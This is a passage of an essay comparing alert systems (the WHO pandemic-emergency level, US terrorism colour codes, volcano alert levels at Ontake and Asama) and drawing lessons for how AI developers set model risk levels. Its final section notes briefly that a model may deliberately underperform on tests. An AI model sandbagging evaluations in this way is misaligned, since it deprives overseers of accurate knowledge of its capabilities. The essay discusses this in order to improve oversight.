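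Countries agreed on June 1, 2024, to amend the International Health Regulations (IHR), and the changes took effect in September 2025. They include a new warning level, the pandemic emergency, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. This level covers a communicable disease that spreads widely, exceeds the capacity of health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption and needs rapid international action. A high risk of the first three effects is enough, so WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

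However, the new level is above the ordinary emergency, while the Ebola panel had wanted one below it. The amendment may help WHO mobilise countries in the worst cases, but it does little to help an official who is unsure whether to issue the first alert.

### A terrorism alert that stayed up

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System on March 11, 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five levels were green, blue, yellow, orange and red. After the Department of Homeland Security was created, its secretary set the level. The public had only a short description of each level, such as "general risk of terrorist attacks" for blue.

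The national level never fell to green or blue. In 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain, the department raised the level for aviation from yellow to red and then lowered it to orange. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the levels had not changed since. DHS's archived page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows the country still at yellow and airlines still at orange in November 2010, more than four years after the plot.

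Officials have an incentive to leave the level raised, because a secretary who lowers it shortly before an attack will take the blame, and keeping it raised for another year has almost no consequences for the secretary. Without a criterion for lowering the level, nobody has to justify keeping it raised.

In July 2009, Secretary Janet Napolitano appointed a task force to review the system. The task force, which reported in September, found "indifference" to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) mentions earlier complaints that officials had used the alerts as a political tool.

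The task force also found that the system had no staff dedicated to running it in a crisis. The system had been issuing alerts for seven years when the task force recommended, in a passage reproduced by Security Debrief, that the department establish "criteria for deciding when an alert shall be made" and a protocol for applying them to new information. The members disagreed about whether to scrap the colours, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* they all agreed that any surviving version needed reform. They proposed three levels, with blue as the new baseline.

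The department replaced the colours altogether in 2011. City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* reproduces the announcement, in which the department promised to tell the public when "a credible threat develops" and to give whatever information it could. Each alert now expires on a set date unless an official extends it, whereas the old colour level stayed in place until an official lowered it.

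### How well volcano alerts have worked

Volcano observatories publish alert levels to tell officials and residents how active a volcano is. Most scales have about four or five levels with short definitions, such as increased potential for an eruption. Fearnley and Beaven (2018) explain in *Volcano alert level systems* that the levels in the United States and New Zealand describe the volcano's current activity, while Japan's also specify what people should do. Scientists usually set the level. At US observatories, the scientist in charge decides, normally by consensus with the staff, and then telephones the main agencies.

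The best evidence on timing comes from *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* by Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014). They compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not raise the level at all | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
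| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level in time | 10 | 5% |

Observatories also raised the level about 60 times, a third of all alerts, without an eruption following. Roughly two in five of the alerts they issued in advance and kept in force therefore ended in an eruption. That hit rate is much higher than we would expect if they had used the 2% cut-off calculated earlier for a danger 50 times as bad as a false alarm. This suggests that the scientists waited for fairly strong evidence.

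Winson and colleagues concluded that observatories should raise levels more freely, since late or missing alerts far outnumbered premature ones. They counted alerts without an eruption as correct responses to real unrest. If those alerts are counted as false alarms instead, the imbalance shrinks, but the 151 late or missing alerts are still more than twice the roughly 65 early or unnecessary ones.

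Some of this delay was unavoidable. Small steam explosions often give no detectable warning, and observatories did better with larger eruptions, anticipating about 30% of them. Observatories also raised the level in advance more often at volcanoes with good monitoring (at least three or four nearby seismometers) than at those with basic monitoring, for 43% of eruptions compared with 14%. The researchers suspected that scientists also hesitated for fear of alarming the public or driving away tourists, but could not test this with their data.

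#### The pull of expected consequences

Interviews give more direct evidence about motives. *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) drew on interviews at five US observatories between 2007 and 2009. Scientists there struggled to work out what a volcano was doing, and their decisions to change level depended on "a complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks". The US levels officially describe only the volcano, but the scientists also considered how changing the level would affect people nearby.

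*The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) summarises a study which found that an alert level above normal can depress house prices and other economic indicators if it lasts through a long period of volcanic unrest. So an unnecessary alert can cost a town money even if nobody evacuates.

Considering the consequences can also be sensible. At Sinabung in 2013, Indonesian scientists did not declare the highest level even when ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because the people below were in little danger. They waited until part of the volcano seemed likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the risk. But an outsider who saw only the level could not have known whether the volcano was calm or the scientists were unwilling to trigger an evacuation.

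Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, objects to this mixing of roles. He thinks alert levels imply that scientists can predict eruptions better than they actually can. He wants scientists to publish probabilities and leave safety decisions to officials. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists and officials can't neatly separate the two jobs in practice, and that they should discuss the uncertainties together.

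Replacing levels with probabilities would probably change how people respond as well as who decides. Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave people an eruption forecast for a hypothetical town and asked whether they would evacuate it. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast stated the probability in words rather than numbers.

### Mount Ontake

On September 10 and 11, 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded the highest daily earthquake counts at Mount Ontake, a volcano popular with hikers, since its eruption in 2007. The agency left the alert at level 1, then labeled "Normal". Yamaoka (2017), in *The Phreatic Eruption of Mt. Ontake Volcano in 2014*, explains that the instruments had detected no ground swelling or volcanic tremor, and far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than in 2007.

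Ontake erupted at 11:52 a.m. on September 27. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the agency raised the level to 3, which tells people to stay away from the volcano, at 12:36 p.m. Fifty-eight people died and five are still missing.

The agency was wrong to be reassured that the signals were weaker than in 2007. Weaker signals are good evidence of safety only if every eruption gives at least as much warning as the 2007 one did, and one eruption can't establish that.

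Bereaved families sued over the agency's judgement. A lower court found in 2022 that officials had breached their duty of care but awarded no damages. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports that the higher court overturned that finding in October 2024. The families appealed to the Supreme Court.

When the agency finally returned Ontake to level 1 in 2017, it kept some restrictions around the crater. By then level 1 meant that people should remember the mountain is an active volcano (The Japan Times, 2017). The new wording was useful and easy to adopt, since the earlier label, "Normal", had implied that the mountain was safe.

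#### Numbers after the disaster

The agency also reviewed its criteria for every volcano and began publishing the revised versions in 2016. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, write that the agency now follows the criteria strictly. In their example of how it sets a threshold, a volcano had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes a day before its last three eruptions. The agency would raise the level at 30, even if the volcano had once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, because it accepts false alarms in order to catch a similar eruption.

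This works only where somebody has recorded earlier eruptions. About half the volcanoes with alert levels in Japan have no such record. For these, the agency sometimes borrows criteria from a similar volcano or uses the most abnormal reading from past unrest.

Alert criteria can miss eruptions even at a volcano with a long observation record. Mount Asama has had an observatory since 1911, and between 2000 and 2018 all five periods of typical unrest came with eruptions. In August 2019 it erupted twice without the usual signs, so the agency's criteria gave it no grounds to raise the alert level beforehand. Researchers later traced the eruptions to a partly blocked channel inside the volcano, and the agency added criteria for this situation in 2024.

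Takagi and Yamasato measured the overall results with a threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect system would score 1. Asama scored 0.40, and the average for Japanese volcanoes with alert levels was 0.20, or four failures for every success. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier results from around the world. Even a well-equipped agency with published rules is still far from issuing reliable warnings, though the average can't show whether the stricter criteria helped.

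### What carries over to AI

Scientists at a volcano observatory can hesitate to issue an alert because they worry about the social harm it could cause, even though the observatory earns nothing from a quiet volcano. An AI developer has similar worries and may also lose revenue, so it has more reason to delay. It can also have a reason to hurry, because a high rating advertises a capable model. Both pressures make the timing less trustworthy, which strengthens the case for having someone other than the developer decide the rating, or at least publish a separate probability, as Papale proposes for volcanoes.

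The Ebola panel's intermediate level would also work well for AI risk. Google's alert thresholds already serve this purpose, and similar thresholds would help most at companies where the first formal level brings expensive safeguards or bad publicity.

Japan's numerical method doesn't transfer well to AI, because developers have no series of past catastrophes whose lowest warning sign they could use as a threshold. Their position is closer to the agency's at volcanoes with no recorded eruptions. But if a developer set its threshold at the highest score of any earlier model, nearly every new flagship model would trigger an alert, because the abilities of AI models keep rising, unlike earthquake counts, which fall again after a period of unrest.

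AI tests are also easier to distort than volcano measurements. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, and its developer chooses the tests, the tools and when to stop testing, whereas a seismometer gives the same reading whether or not an alert would be convenient. Better instruments seem to have helped observatories a great deal, but an AI developer could buy better tests and still use them badly.

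An eruption eventually shows whether the alert level was right, but events rarely show whether an AI level or a terrorism alert was right. If a developer rates a model as critical, adds strong safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been that dangerous. Nobody can calculate a threat score from such cases.

An expiry date on AI risk levels, like the one on the newer terrorism alerts, would help, but it should prompt a new assessment instead of automatically removing the safeguards. A terrorist plot ends when the police arrest the plotters, but a model keeps its capabilities, so the danger falls only if defences improve.

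Unlike volcanologists, developers can stop the hazard, which is a large advantage. The scientists at Ontake could only warn people to keep away. A developer that is unsure about a model can stop training it, isolate it and take another month to decide, as OpenAI partly did with Astra in August 2026. A slow decision is therefore much less dangerous in AI than in volcanology, provided the developer restricts the model as soon as it has serious doubts.
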